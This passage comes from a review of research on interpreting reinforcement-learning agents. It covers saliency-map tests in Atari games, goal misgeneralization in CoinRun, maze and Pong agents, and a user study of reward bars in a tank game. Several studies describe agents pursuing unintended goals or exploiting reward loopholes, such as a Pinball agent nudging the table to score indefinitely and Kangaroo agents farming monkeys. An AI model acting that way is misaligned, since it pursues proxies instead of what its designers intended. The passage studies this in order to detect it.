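| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 timesteps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 timesteps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| One number from 0 to 200, fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| 3,000 at first, then falling by 1 to 20 every timestep | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

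The agent earned less reward with false scores, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the display changed over time almost as it had before. Even at the highest correlation for the object maps, 0.274, differences in brightness account for less than 8% of the variation in reward.

The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but in its table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The discrepancy matters less because the p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats 1,000 successive moments as independent, which they are not. The researchers' handling of deaths could also have produced some correlation by itself. When the agent died, they kept its reward at the last value and set the saliency to zero, so both fell below their values in the unaltered game.

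Atrey and colleagues conclude that behaviour is "underdetermined by salience", because the score was about equally bright whether the agent was playing well or heading for an early death. Brightness alone therefore can't show what the agent does with the score. But the maps also suggested that the score mattered to this agent, and that surprising reading was correct, since changing the score changed how it played.

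The steady brightness isn't evidence against the maps either, because the network could be equally sensitive to a true score and a false one while choosing different actions. Similarly, a sat-nav depends as much on a false position signal as on a true one, but gives different directions.

If the agent used the score to track its place along a route, a false score would make it lose its place, which would explain the drop in reward. But unfamiliar numbers might also have disrupted the network more generally. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have had to measure whether the agent left its usual path or jumped to the part of the route that matched the false score.

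Huber and colleagues give another reason a saliency map might highlight the score: it is a good indicator of how much the current situation is worth. Most of the saliency methods they tested on four Atari games regularly highlighted it. The exception was Puri and colleagues' method, which highlights only what affects the chosen action. It never highlighted the score in the maps Huber's team inspected. A bright score may therefore reflect the agent's estimate of future reward and have little to do with its next move. This can't fully explain the results in Amidar, where false scores changed the play. In Breakout, by contrast, Beylier and colleagues altered the score display and the wall above the bricks and found no measurable effect on any of their agents.

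### Moving the Amidar enemies

Atrey and colleagues had the impression from the saliency maps that enemies became brighter as they got closer to the character. The natural reading is that the agent avoids nearby enemies because it has learned to identify them.

They first checked the impression itself on 1,000 frames of ordinary play. If it was right, brightness should have fallen as distance increased, giving a negative correlation for each of the five enemies. With object maps, only one enemy showed a clear correlation of this kind (−0.275). One showed a weak correlation in the wrong direction (0.119), and the other three showed almost none. (For one of those three the paper prints −0.298, but the p-value next to it fits −0.030, so this is probably a misprint.)

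The researchers then moved enemies nearer to the character or farther away and measured the brightness again. Distance had almost no effect. The slopes ranged from −0.033 to 0.013, and none was statistically significant. The researchers took the original impression as an example of how easily people see a pattern that isn't there.

The paper's verdict on the blurred-patch maps is too harsh. It reports no correlation for them, but its appendix gives significant negative correlations between distance and brightness for all five enemies in ordinary play, from −0.19 to −0.32. Nearby enemies therefore tended to be somewhat brighter on those maps. This may be because the blur around a nearby enemy also covers part of the character, which is nearly always bright. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant effect in the predicted direction (−0.126), although they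 had fewer measurements for the other four.

The test shows that an enemy's brightness on the object maps can't be used to judge how close it is to the agent. It doesn't settle whether the agent avoids enemies, since an agent could respond strongly to enemies at any distance but run only from close ones.

Tosch and colleagues had directly tested whether the agent avoided enemies. In the version of Amidar used for training, the enemies follow fixed loops. The researchers started the enemies close to the character and varied how they moved, for example by having them turn at random at each junction or chase the character on sight. The agent did surprisingly well at first, but only because it used a jump button that lets the character get past enemies. Without the button, it died quickly whenever the nearby enemies didn't follow their usual loops.

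They concluded that their agents might have memorised the enemies' usual routes without learning to dodge them. Enemies that chase the character would be harder for any player, so a quick death in that version proves little. Random enemies make a better test because they don't hunt the character, so an agent that responded to where they were should have dodged them some of the time. In ordinary play, the enemies are always where they were last time, so an agent that has memorised a safe route looks just like one that is dodging them. Memorisation would also fit with the agents' use of the score to keep track of their place, since an agent that relies on a memorised route needs some way to tell how far along it is.

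### Why "exploratory"

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool", because the maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't establish which are true. In Amidar, for example, the score was bright on the map, which led the researchers to suspect that the agent depended on it. Few people would have guessed this from watching the game, but the researchers had to change the score to confirm it.

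Some tests don't require rewriting the game. The researchers point out that the enemy hypothesis already looked doubtful in recorded play, before they had moved anything. They could also have edited the Breakout screens as images, though that would have taken more work.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used saliency in both ways. Their maps of an agent playing Atari Pinball were bright at a few high-scoring switches and dark at the flippers. They went back to the games where this happened and found that the agent nudged the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a switch, scoring indefinitely without using the flippers. In this case, they used the map to decide where to look and drew their conclusion from the agent's play.

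For Breakout, the researchers relied on the maps much more. Over six training runs, the tunnel area became more salient late in training, which they took as a sign that the agent had learned to dig tunnels at the corners as a strategy. But the same increase would also be expected from an agent that favoured one spot, once it had become good enough to make holes there. The researchers did not move the tunnel to test which explanation was right.

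The results of the three tests by Atrey and colleagues may not generalize to other saliency maps. They used one agent per game and describe their choice of agent as arbitrary, because they were mainly proposing a method. They also chose hypotheses that were "atypical, interesting or popular" instead of drawing a sample from their survey, which includes no claims about Amidar. The tests show that a plausible interpretation of a map can fail when tested, but not how many of the other 43 claims would fail.

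### Replies and later work

In the 2022 version of their paper, Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues relied on people inspecting maps both to form the hypotheses and to test them. When a hypothesis fails, they argue, it is unclear whether the map misrepresented the network or the researchers misread an accurate map. The criticism of inspection fits the Breakout test but is less fair to the two Amidar tests, where the researchers measured saliency and calculated correlations. The uncertainty about why a hypothesis failed applies to all three tests.

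Huber and colleagues tested the maps without relying on human interpretation. They hid the whole screen from the agent and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map marked as most important. If the map was accurate, the agent's output for its original action should have recovered quickly. They compared five saliency-map methods on 1,000 screens from each of four games, and none did well on every version of the test.

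The results depended on what the researchers used to hide the pixels. Maps made by blacking out parts of the screen did well when the test also used black, and poorly when it used random noise. In one version of the noise test, maps with random values did slightly better than all the real ones in Frostbite and Space Invaders, until the researchers adjusted two of the methods. So an interpretation can be wrong because the map is wrong, even if the person read it correctly.

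*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) defends saliency maps as a way to find faults, and argues that they can expose agents that earn a high reward by memorising what to do. This is close to the exploratory use that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

Beylier and colleagues (2025) give the fullest answer so far. They accept the criticism and build the missing tests into their method. They train many agents instead of one, repeat the main measurements with other saliency methods, and check the results against behaviour. One such check was their test with recoloured Breakout bricks. Another, which used a version of Pong with two balls, comes closer to testing what an agent is pursuing.

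The first ball followed the usual rules of Pong. For some agents the second ball earned nothing, and for others it earned a reward every time it bounced off their paddle. In both groups, the ball that offered more reward was more salient. This was the first ball when the second earned nothing, and the second ball when every bounce earned a reward. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had been more salient, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

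The agents that earned nothing from the second ball still hit it sometimes, and the ball kept some of its saliency. Someone who knew only the agents' reward function would have expected them to ignore the ball, so in this case the saliency measurements were a better guide to their behavior.

This is better evidence than a striking frame from one agent's game, but it has limits. The reward affected both the saliency and the choice of ball, so the two would tend to agree when averaged over a group, even if a map of one agent couldn't predict which ball that agent would go for. The method also needs a list of objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues warn that it may miss relations between them, such as distances and speeds. The ideas that an Amidar agent avoids nearby enemies and that a Breakout agent lines up the ball with a tunnel both depend on such relations.

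## Pong, CoinRun and maze agents: what happened when the game was changed

The tests of the Breakout and Amidar readings mostly measured what happened to a saliency map. Researchers can also test a reading directly, without the maps, by changing the game so that two possible goals call for different moves and seeing which move the agent makes. Several agents that played their training game very well have failed this kind of test.

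### A coin that was always at the end

CoinRun is a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. Collecting the coin gives the only reward and ends the level. A program generates the levels, so an agent trained on enough of them has to learn to handle obstacles in general rather than memorise routes.

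The coin is always to the right, so an agent that had only learned to go right would make the same moves and earn the same reward as one that had learned to pursue the coin. Someone who watches a trained agent clear the obstacles and take the coin in level after level will probably still say that it is after the coin, and the reward function seems to confirm this.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it reward in training.

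An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about preventing this behaviour, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage might come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A viewer who only counted coins would have seen the agent succeed more often than not in the changed game, and might have felt surer that it wanted the coin. The levels where the coin lay off the agent's path and it kept going right were better evidence of what it was pursuing.

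Instead of simply going right, the agent might have been heading for the wall, since the coin always lay next to one in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the end wall. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had instead learned to give its highest estimate just to the left of the wall. In 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. Anyone judging the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have expected the agent to stop at the wall. This is another reason to doubt the "tunneling mode" that Greydanus and colleagues inferred from a critic's saliency map in Breakout.

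Agents missed the coin much less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere. Both results suggest that the coin's fixed position had misled viewers and the agent. A person who knew how the researchers had placed the coins would have had good reason to doubt that the agent was pursuing them, even before watching it play.

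### Telling a wrong goal from a lost agent

The same team made two other games in which the obvious description of the agent was ambiguous. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A viewer who said it was after the yellow line would have been right about every training maze without knowing whether the colour or the shape mattered. It is hard to call the gem a wrong goal, since nothing in training had favoured colour or shape.

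In the other game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the game was changed to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. This contradicts the purpose most people would give for its behavior in the training games, that it collected keys in order to open chests.

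In all these cases the agent still acted with skill. An agent can also do badly in a changed game because it no longer knows what to do, and that would say little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell the two apart. They ask whether some goal would explain the agent's path τ better than a fixed rule of behaviour with no goal would. The probability of the path, if the agent has a goal, is

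p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here R is a possible reward function, η(R) is how plausible it seems in advance, p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent pursuing R would take path τ, and Σ sums over every R considered. A similar sum is then calculated for policies without a goal. An agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little reward and the first sum is larger than the second.

The researchers tested the method in a small grid world where each square was a possible goal. When they moved the goal and the agent went competently to the goal's old location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent had a goal. When they moved the starting point and an agent that had memorised its route got stuck, the probability was 0.0674. The researchers acknowledge that the sums quickly become impossible to calculate in larger games, so in CoinRun people still have to judge by eye whether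 the agent looks competent.

### Pong with the opponent hidden

Delfosse and colleagues studied a Pong agent whose decisions people could read. Instead of pixels, they gave it a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as the distance from its paddle to the ball. The agent chose its moves with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those quantities. When the researchers inspected the tree, they found that the agent was comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball.

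A Pong agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

To test whether ordinary networks trained on pixels had learned something else, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play, although a person who can see the ball can return it without seeing the opponent. In the normal game, the pixel agents had won by an average of 16.4 points, while random play loses by 20.7.

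Watching the agent could not have revealed whether it was following the ball or the opponent's paddle, because both almost always pointed to the same move. A viewer who watched the opponent could have noticed that its paddle followed the ball, and so that the agent might be following either one, but only changing the game could show which.

The saliency maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball. Delfosse and colleagues note that a viewer would take this to mean that the agent was aiming to send the ball past its opponent, and they conclude that the result calls the faithfulness of such maps into question. That seems only partly fair, because the maps highlighted the opponent's paddle and the agent did depend on it. But they could not show that the agent was using the paddle as a stand-in for the ball.

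When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the readable agents, these agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. So an agent can play well without seeing the opponent, but the original agents had never needed to learn how.

Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but it differs from the CoinRun case, in which the agent ran competently to the wrong place. The Pong agent failed to catch the ball at all. A viewer who said it was trying to get the ball past the opponent may have been right about its aim but wrong about the information it used, like the students who thought the agent with hint pixels was following the ball.

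### Easier games and lower scores

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games so that researchers could run such tests routinely. The collection had grown to more than 224 variations by the time of the largest study so far, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). The original games' source code is not public, so the researchers change the game's memory while it runs. To make a "lazy" Pong opponent, for example, they keep resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The opponent stays visible, but its position no longer shows where the ball is.

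Most of the changes were meant to make a game easier or leave it as hard as before, since a drop in score on a harder game would prove little. The table shows the scores of six kinds of agent on three games, before and after the change. Each score is an average over the middle half of the games played, ranked by score.

| Agent | Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches | Freeway: all cars stopped | Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts |
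|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 → −15 | 27 → 0 | 9,669 → 19 |
| C51 | 5 → −13 | 32 → 0 | 7,456 → 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 → −18 | 33 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 |
| MDQN | 20 → −16 | 34 → 0.4 | 13,588 → 81 |
| PPO | 18 → −15 | 31 → 7.6 | 13,525 → 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 → 6 | 33 → 35 | 6,244 → 0 |

Five of the six agents went from beating the Pong opponent to losing heavily. IMPALA lost only three points, which is within the margin of error. The interpretation that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle therefore applies only to particular agents, and it may not fit another agent trained on the same game with the same reward.

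In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road. A viewer who sees the agent cross about 30 times in a game will naturally say that it is trying to cross. In one modified version, all the cars were stopped, which makes crossing trivial, yet four of the agents hardly ever crossed. In a second version that also stopped all the cars, PPO and MDQN did better than in normal traffic, with 39 and 40 crossings, while IMPALA fell to 11. Researchers would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the same agents depending on which version they tested.

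Kangaroo shows that it is not always necessary to change a game to see what an agent is pursuing. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo is trying to reach her captive joey on the top floor. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more points than climbing. Anyone could see this by watching the play and ignoring the story. Removing the monkeys adds only a little evidence. The agents' scores had to drop somewhat without monkeys to punch, but the agents could still have earned points from fruit and from reaching the joey, and they earned almost none.

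Blüml and colleagues also tested people. Each person practised one game, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. (The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134.) Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, including the three in the table. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. Practice may account for part of the improvement, because everyone played the changed version last, but it can hardly account for the gap between people and most of the agents. That gap helps explain why viewers misjudge the agents. A viewer who could cross an empty road as easily as a busy one is likely to assume that the agent could too.

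These scores are still only rough evidence about goals. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. The drop shows that the agent depended on the exact layout of the screen, but not whether it had been aiming at individual aliens. To learn what an agent is pursuing, researchers have to look at where it goes, as they did in CoinRun.

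### A mouse that sometimes goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese in other parts of the maze.

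In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, trained with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five squares. They concentrated on mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Until the mouse reaches the fork, the same moves lead toward both. In training, the mouse had nearly always reached the corner region before it came to such a fork, so watching it train could not have shown which goal it would follow at forks elsewhere in the maze.

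When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent reached it in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes with a decision square. In others it went to the corner, and in a few it went to neither. Someone who assumed the agent wanted the cheese would have predicted its destination correctly more often than not. The short summary that the agent had learned to go to the corner would lead one to expect otherwise. But the 71.4% includes mazes of all sizes, and in the smallest ones the cheese is never far from the corner.

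The researchers then tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. A statistical model using all three was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

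The researchers also changed the network. About halfway through it, they found that 11 of 128 sets of values seemed to track the cheese. They replaced these values with ones recorded in another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single value out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to a spot they had chosen. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the corner, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect. The network therefore contained something that steered the mouse towards cheese, even though the mouse sometimes walked past it.

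### Predictions made before the results

The maze project is unusual because people wrote down what they expected. The team's ideas came from watching videos of the agent in mazes with the cheese moved. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, later tested them on 5,239 mazes. He found strong evidence that the distance from the cheese to the corner and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese mattered. The evidence for the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was weak, and including it made no difference to the accuracy of predictions in a second batch of games. The apparent effect of a fourth factor, the distance from the fork to the corner, was a statistical artefact. The published paper is more confident about the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and reports mostly consistent findings in more than a dozen other networks.

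So two or three of the four ideas the researchers got from watching were good. But they were watching the changed game, with cheese in places where the two goals conflicted. Videos of the training mazes would have given them very little evidence.

Before publishing any results, the team leader, Alex Turner, invited readers to forecast them (TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*). The readers knew how the agent had been trained and that it was a known case of goal misgeneralization. One reader estimated the probability that each distance would matter with the other distances held constant. The table compares these estimates with Grietzer's findings.

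| A shorter distance makes the cheese more likely | Reader's probability | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in steps | 92% | Not supported once the other distances were included |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 90% | Strong evidence |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | 73% | Strong evidence |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | 70% | Weak evidence |
| Fork to corner, straight line | 35% | Not supported |
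| Fork to corner, in steps | 32% | Not supported |

The reader leaned toward the right answer on five of the six and was wrong about the one that seemed most certain. That is a respectable result, but the distances overlap so much that the statistics can't separate them cleanly. Another reader, who had talked to the team, thought the mouse might go for cheese within about five squares and ignore it beyond that, and that only the straight-line distance would matter. Grietzer found that the effect of distance was gradual, and that the evidence was better for the number of steps than for straight-line distance.

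Readers agreed much less about what kind of goal the agent had. They gave probabilities from 0.5% to 80% that it planned towards a single objective, though the reader who said 80% may have written after the results came out. Those who answered a related question gave a 60% to 85% chance that the team would conclude that the agent combined tendencies to seek cheese and to seek the corner. The team did conclude this, but it was judging its own question and favoured a theory that predicted this answer.

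These forecasts are the most direct evidence here of researchers' mental models, but they come from a handful of volunteers, and some can't be scored. For example, one reader was 75% confident that the mouse would reach the cheese less than a third of the time when it was in the top-left or bottom-right of a very large maze, but the published success rate doesn't separate mazes by size or cheese position.

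### One wrong goal or several that depend on the situation

Langosco and colleagues describe each of their agents with a single replacement goal, such as "move right" or "go to the corner". Mini and colleagues argue that their agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They favour shard theory, which treats an agent as a collection of learned tendencies, each stronger in situations like those where it earned reward.

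The effect of straight-line distance is the researchers' best argument against a single simple goal. If the agent put fixed values on the cheese and the corner, and discounted both by the time needed to reach them, only the number of steps should matter, because the mouse can't walk through walls. This account fails if cheese that is close in a straight line also attracts the mouse when the path to it is long. However, Grietzer's evidence was weakest for this effect.

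Grietzer also describes a single-goal account that might still work, in which the agent gains something each turn for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, but ignores that the cheese ends the game. The team doubted that this account would predict the agent's choices well, but had not tested it. One reader objected that the network was too weak to support general conclusions, and predicted that a more capable one would be better described as simply looking for cheese.

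A mixed description can be stretched to fit almost anything, so it is useful only if it predicts choices in new situations. The one for the maze agent does, at least to some extent. A mixed description may also fit the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues compared that agent with one that could not see the coin, and the agent that could see it missed it slightly less often. If the comparison is sound, the coin weakly influenced an agent that mostly just went right, so "it wants the coin" was exaggerated but not completely wrong.

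## Strategy games: what students and experienced players made of an agent

Unlike most viewers, the readers who made forecasts about the maze mouse knew how the researchers had trained it. Two studies at Oregon State University examined how people without AI training interpret a player in a strategy game, where a single move can serve several aims. In one, students watched an agent play a small tank game, some with explanations and some without. In the other, StarCraft players tried to understand an "AI" that was really a person.

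### A tank, four quadrants and 14 decisions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built their own game because different viewers of commercial strategy games tend to notice different events. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. The map also contains forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some of them enemies and some allies, and the agent must attack one of them at each decision. It gains points when enemies are hurt and loses points when it or its allies are. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, and the round ends when it dies. A large fort may be worth more points than a small one, but it also does more damage, so the agent can lose points later by attacking it.

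The 124 participants were students. The researchers excluded anyone who studied computer science or had taken an AI course. About half studied engineering, and 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers divided them into four groups of about 31. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw the game with both.

Everyone watched the same 14 decisions. Before each one, they clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words.

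The researchers told participants that a saliency map was like "where the eyeballs of the AI fall", and hoped people would infer the agent's intentions from this "gaze". They made the maps by altering one object at a time, such as by turning an ally into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and measuring how much the agent's estimate of future reward changed. These alterations make more sense in the game than a blurred patch does. But like the blurred-patch maps, these maps didn't show whether an object raised or lowered the estimate.

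### How reward bars work

A Q-value is a single number. If attacking a fort has a Q-value of 70 and attacking a tank has one of 55, a viewer can see which the agent prefers but not why. Reward decomposition splits each number into parts. In the tank game, the researchers divided the reward into six types and trained a separate neural network to estimate the future reward of each type. The Q-value of an action is the sum of the six estimates:

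Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest sum, and the viewer sees each estimate as a bar. The table gives invented numbers for a scene where an enemy tank threatens an allied city and a large enemy fort stands elsewhere on the map.

| Type of reward | Attack the fort | Attack the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | +60 | +35 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | +110 | +70 |
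| Friendly fort damaged | −15 | −15 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −20 | −20 |
| Town or city damaged | −25 | −5 |
| Town or city destroyed | −40 | −10 |
| **Total** | **+70** | **+55** |

The agent attacks the fort. The bars show that it expects to lose 50 more points over the city by doing so, and to gain 65 more from enemy forts. So the agent had considered the city and valued it, which someone who saw only the attack might not realize. The bars for forts are also large and positive for attacking the tank, because the estimates include forts the agent expects to attack later.

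Reward bars have an advantage over saliency maps because the agent chooses its actions by adding up the numbers the bars show. But they nearly give the viewer the answer. The researchers took the six types and their names from the reward function, so the bars partly show what the agent was trained on. The bars are also estimates and can be wrong. Researchers have also tried them on Pac-Man agents, with different results.

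### Better descriptions with both explanations

The researchers scored the descriptions against their own account of the agent. They gave 25% for each of four basic ideas: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for subtler points and took a little off for mistakes.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a large gap in average scores, about 23 percentage points, but scores also varied widely within each group (standard deviation of about 31 points).

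The researchers then compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and did the same for saliency maps. The bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while the result for the maps was marginal (p = 0.086). These comparisons don't fully separate the effects of the bars and the maps, because half of the people who saw the bars also saw the maps.

The groups with reward bars also happened to have more engineering students, 59% and 66% compared with 39% in each of the other groups. This probably doesn't explain the result, since engineering students wrote only slightly better descriptions than other students overall (a correlation of 0.08). In the group with no explanation, people with more experience of strategy games tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), but in the two groups with reward bars they did not. The bars may have given less experienced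 players some of what experienced players could work out from the game.

In their descriptions, 46 people wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score. They included 36 of the people who had seen reward bars (58%) and 10 of those who had not (16%). The difference is large but unsurprising, because the researchers had introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", and the people who saw them had read 14 sets of these predictions.

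The agent tended to attack recklessly when the tank was close to death, and there is weak evidence that saliency maps helped people notice that it behaved differently then. Of the 15 people who noticed, ten had seen the maps, but seven or eight would be expected by chance because half of all participants had seen them.

### Losses that would never come

The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. They often predicted heavy losses from harm to allies, even for actions that attacked an enemy. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia" and trace it to the training algorithm, SARSA. For each type of reward c, the algorithm corrects the estimate by the rule

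Qc(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qc(s, a) + α [ Rc(s, a) + γ Qc(s′, a′) ]

This rule resembles the one given earlier for Q-values, except that it uses the value of a′, the action the agent will actually take in the next situation, instead of the value of the best action there. During training, the agent took some actions at random to discover what they led to, 90% of the time at first and 10% by the end. Some of those random actions were attacks on its own allies, and the estimates include the resulting losses.

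Suppose that two of the four possible targets are always allies and that the agent loses 100 points for attacking one. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it will attack an ally in 5% of its decisions and lose an average of 5 points per decision. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the game, the estimated future loss is 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 points. After training, the researchers switch off the random actions and the agent no longer attacks allies when it can avoid it, but the bar for harm to allies still shows −45.

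Eight of the 62 people who saw reward bars described this flaw, and no one else did. If the bars had made no difference, the chance that all eight would have seen them is about 0.3%. One of the eight wrote that the agent seemed "afraid of what might happen" if a map contained nothing but friendly forts, which describes its estimates very well.

The person with the highest score went further and wrote that the agent attacked the largest, healthiest base to take as much damage as possible, because dying sooner would spare its allies. This could be right if the agent predicts that each extra decision will bring losses, since it would then favor a shorter life. But an agent pursuing the points from large forts could make the same attacks. Retraining the agent with a rule that ignores random actions, then checking whether it still chose those targets, would help distinguish the two explanations,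 but the paper doesn't report doing this.

### Predicting the next attack

The groups that wrote better descriptions were not reliably better at predicting what the agent would do. One or the other of the groups with reward bars was the most accurate at five of the 14 decisions, and so was the group with only saliency maps at five. The people with no explanation did best at several others. No group clearly improved during the session, but the decisions varied so much in difficulty that some learning could have gone unnoticed.

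The table shows the decisions that the researchers discuss in most detail. Choosing one of the four quadrants at random would be right 25% of the time.

| Decisions | What made them easy or hard | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | The choice was fairly obvious; at 3 and 5 there was only one enemy | At least 75% correct even without an explanation |
| 4 and 7 | The agent ignored an enemy tank | No group above 25%, but people with reward bars did better |
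| 6, 9 and 11 | A simple rule could be enough; at 6 the agent attacked the enemy with the least health | Best with no explanation, worst with both |
| 10 and 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group above 25% |

Decision 4 was the clearest case of people expecting the agent to have a purpose it did not have. An enemy tank was threatening an allied city, and many participants expected the agent to attack the tank, but it attacked a different enemy. Some participants pointed to the tank's low health and others to the danger it posed. At one of the decisions with a tank, a participant explained that "before attacking you need to save your territory first".

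The paper reports that 77% of people got decision 4 wrong, but also that only 19 people got it right, which would make 85% wrong. About 13 of the 19 had seen reward bars, and one explained that destroying a fort brings more points than destroying a tank. The bars seem to have helped, but most people who saw them were still wrong.

The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack. This may be because its six types of reward cover forts, towns and cities, but not damaging or destroying tanks. Attacking a tank could therefore benefit the agent only indirectly, for example by preventing damage to a city. The students had learned that hurting enemies earned points, and they reasonably assumed that this applied to tanks. The Pac-Man viewers made a similar mistake when they expected an agent to go for a cherry because it was worth more in the game.

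At decision 6, a participant who had seen no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another, who had seen both explanations, tried to combine the tank's own health, whether each object was an ally or an enemy, and the agent's supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong quadrant. The researchers blamed the mistake on too much information. But by their own scoring rubric, the agent generally preferred healthy targets, so the participant with no explanation may have had a worse general rule that happened to fit this decision.

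Reward bars also changed how people made their predictions, often leading them to guess what the next bars would look like. People who saw only the bars did this in 3.5 of their 14 answers on average, compared with 1.0 for people who saw only saliency maps. The bars-only group also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. This approach may have helped when a target's value was the deciding factor. It would have been less useful at decision 10, which everyone in the bars-only group got wrong and where the tank's own health may have been important.

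Whatever they had seen, people almost always gave a reason for the agent's next move. Going by the published averages, they called the agent random or its choices baseless in only about three of some 1,700 answers, one of which described it as "rogue and insane". The question practically required a reason, since it asked why the agent would attack the chosen object. Still, people kept giving reasons after many of their earlier ones had led to wrong predictions.

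### The cost of more explanation

After the session, participants rated how demanding the task was on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with separate 21-point scales for mental demand, time pressure, effort and other kinds of load. Those who had seen reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation.

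People who saw both explanations also felt more pressed for time than one would expect from adding the separate effects of the two. At every decision, they actually took longer than the basic time for the game plus the average extra time for each explanation. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups together.

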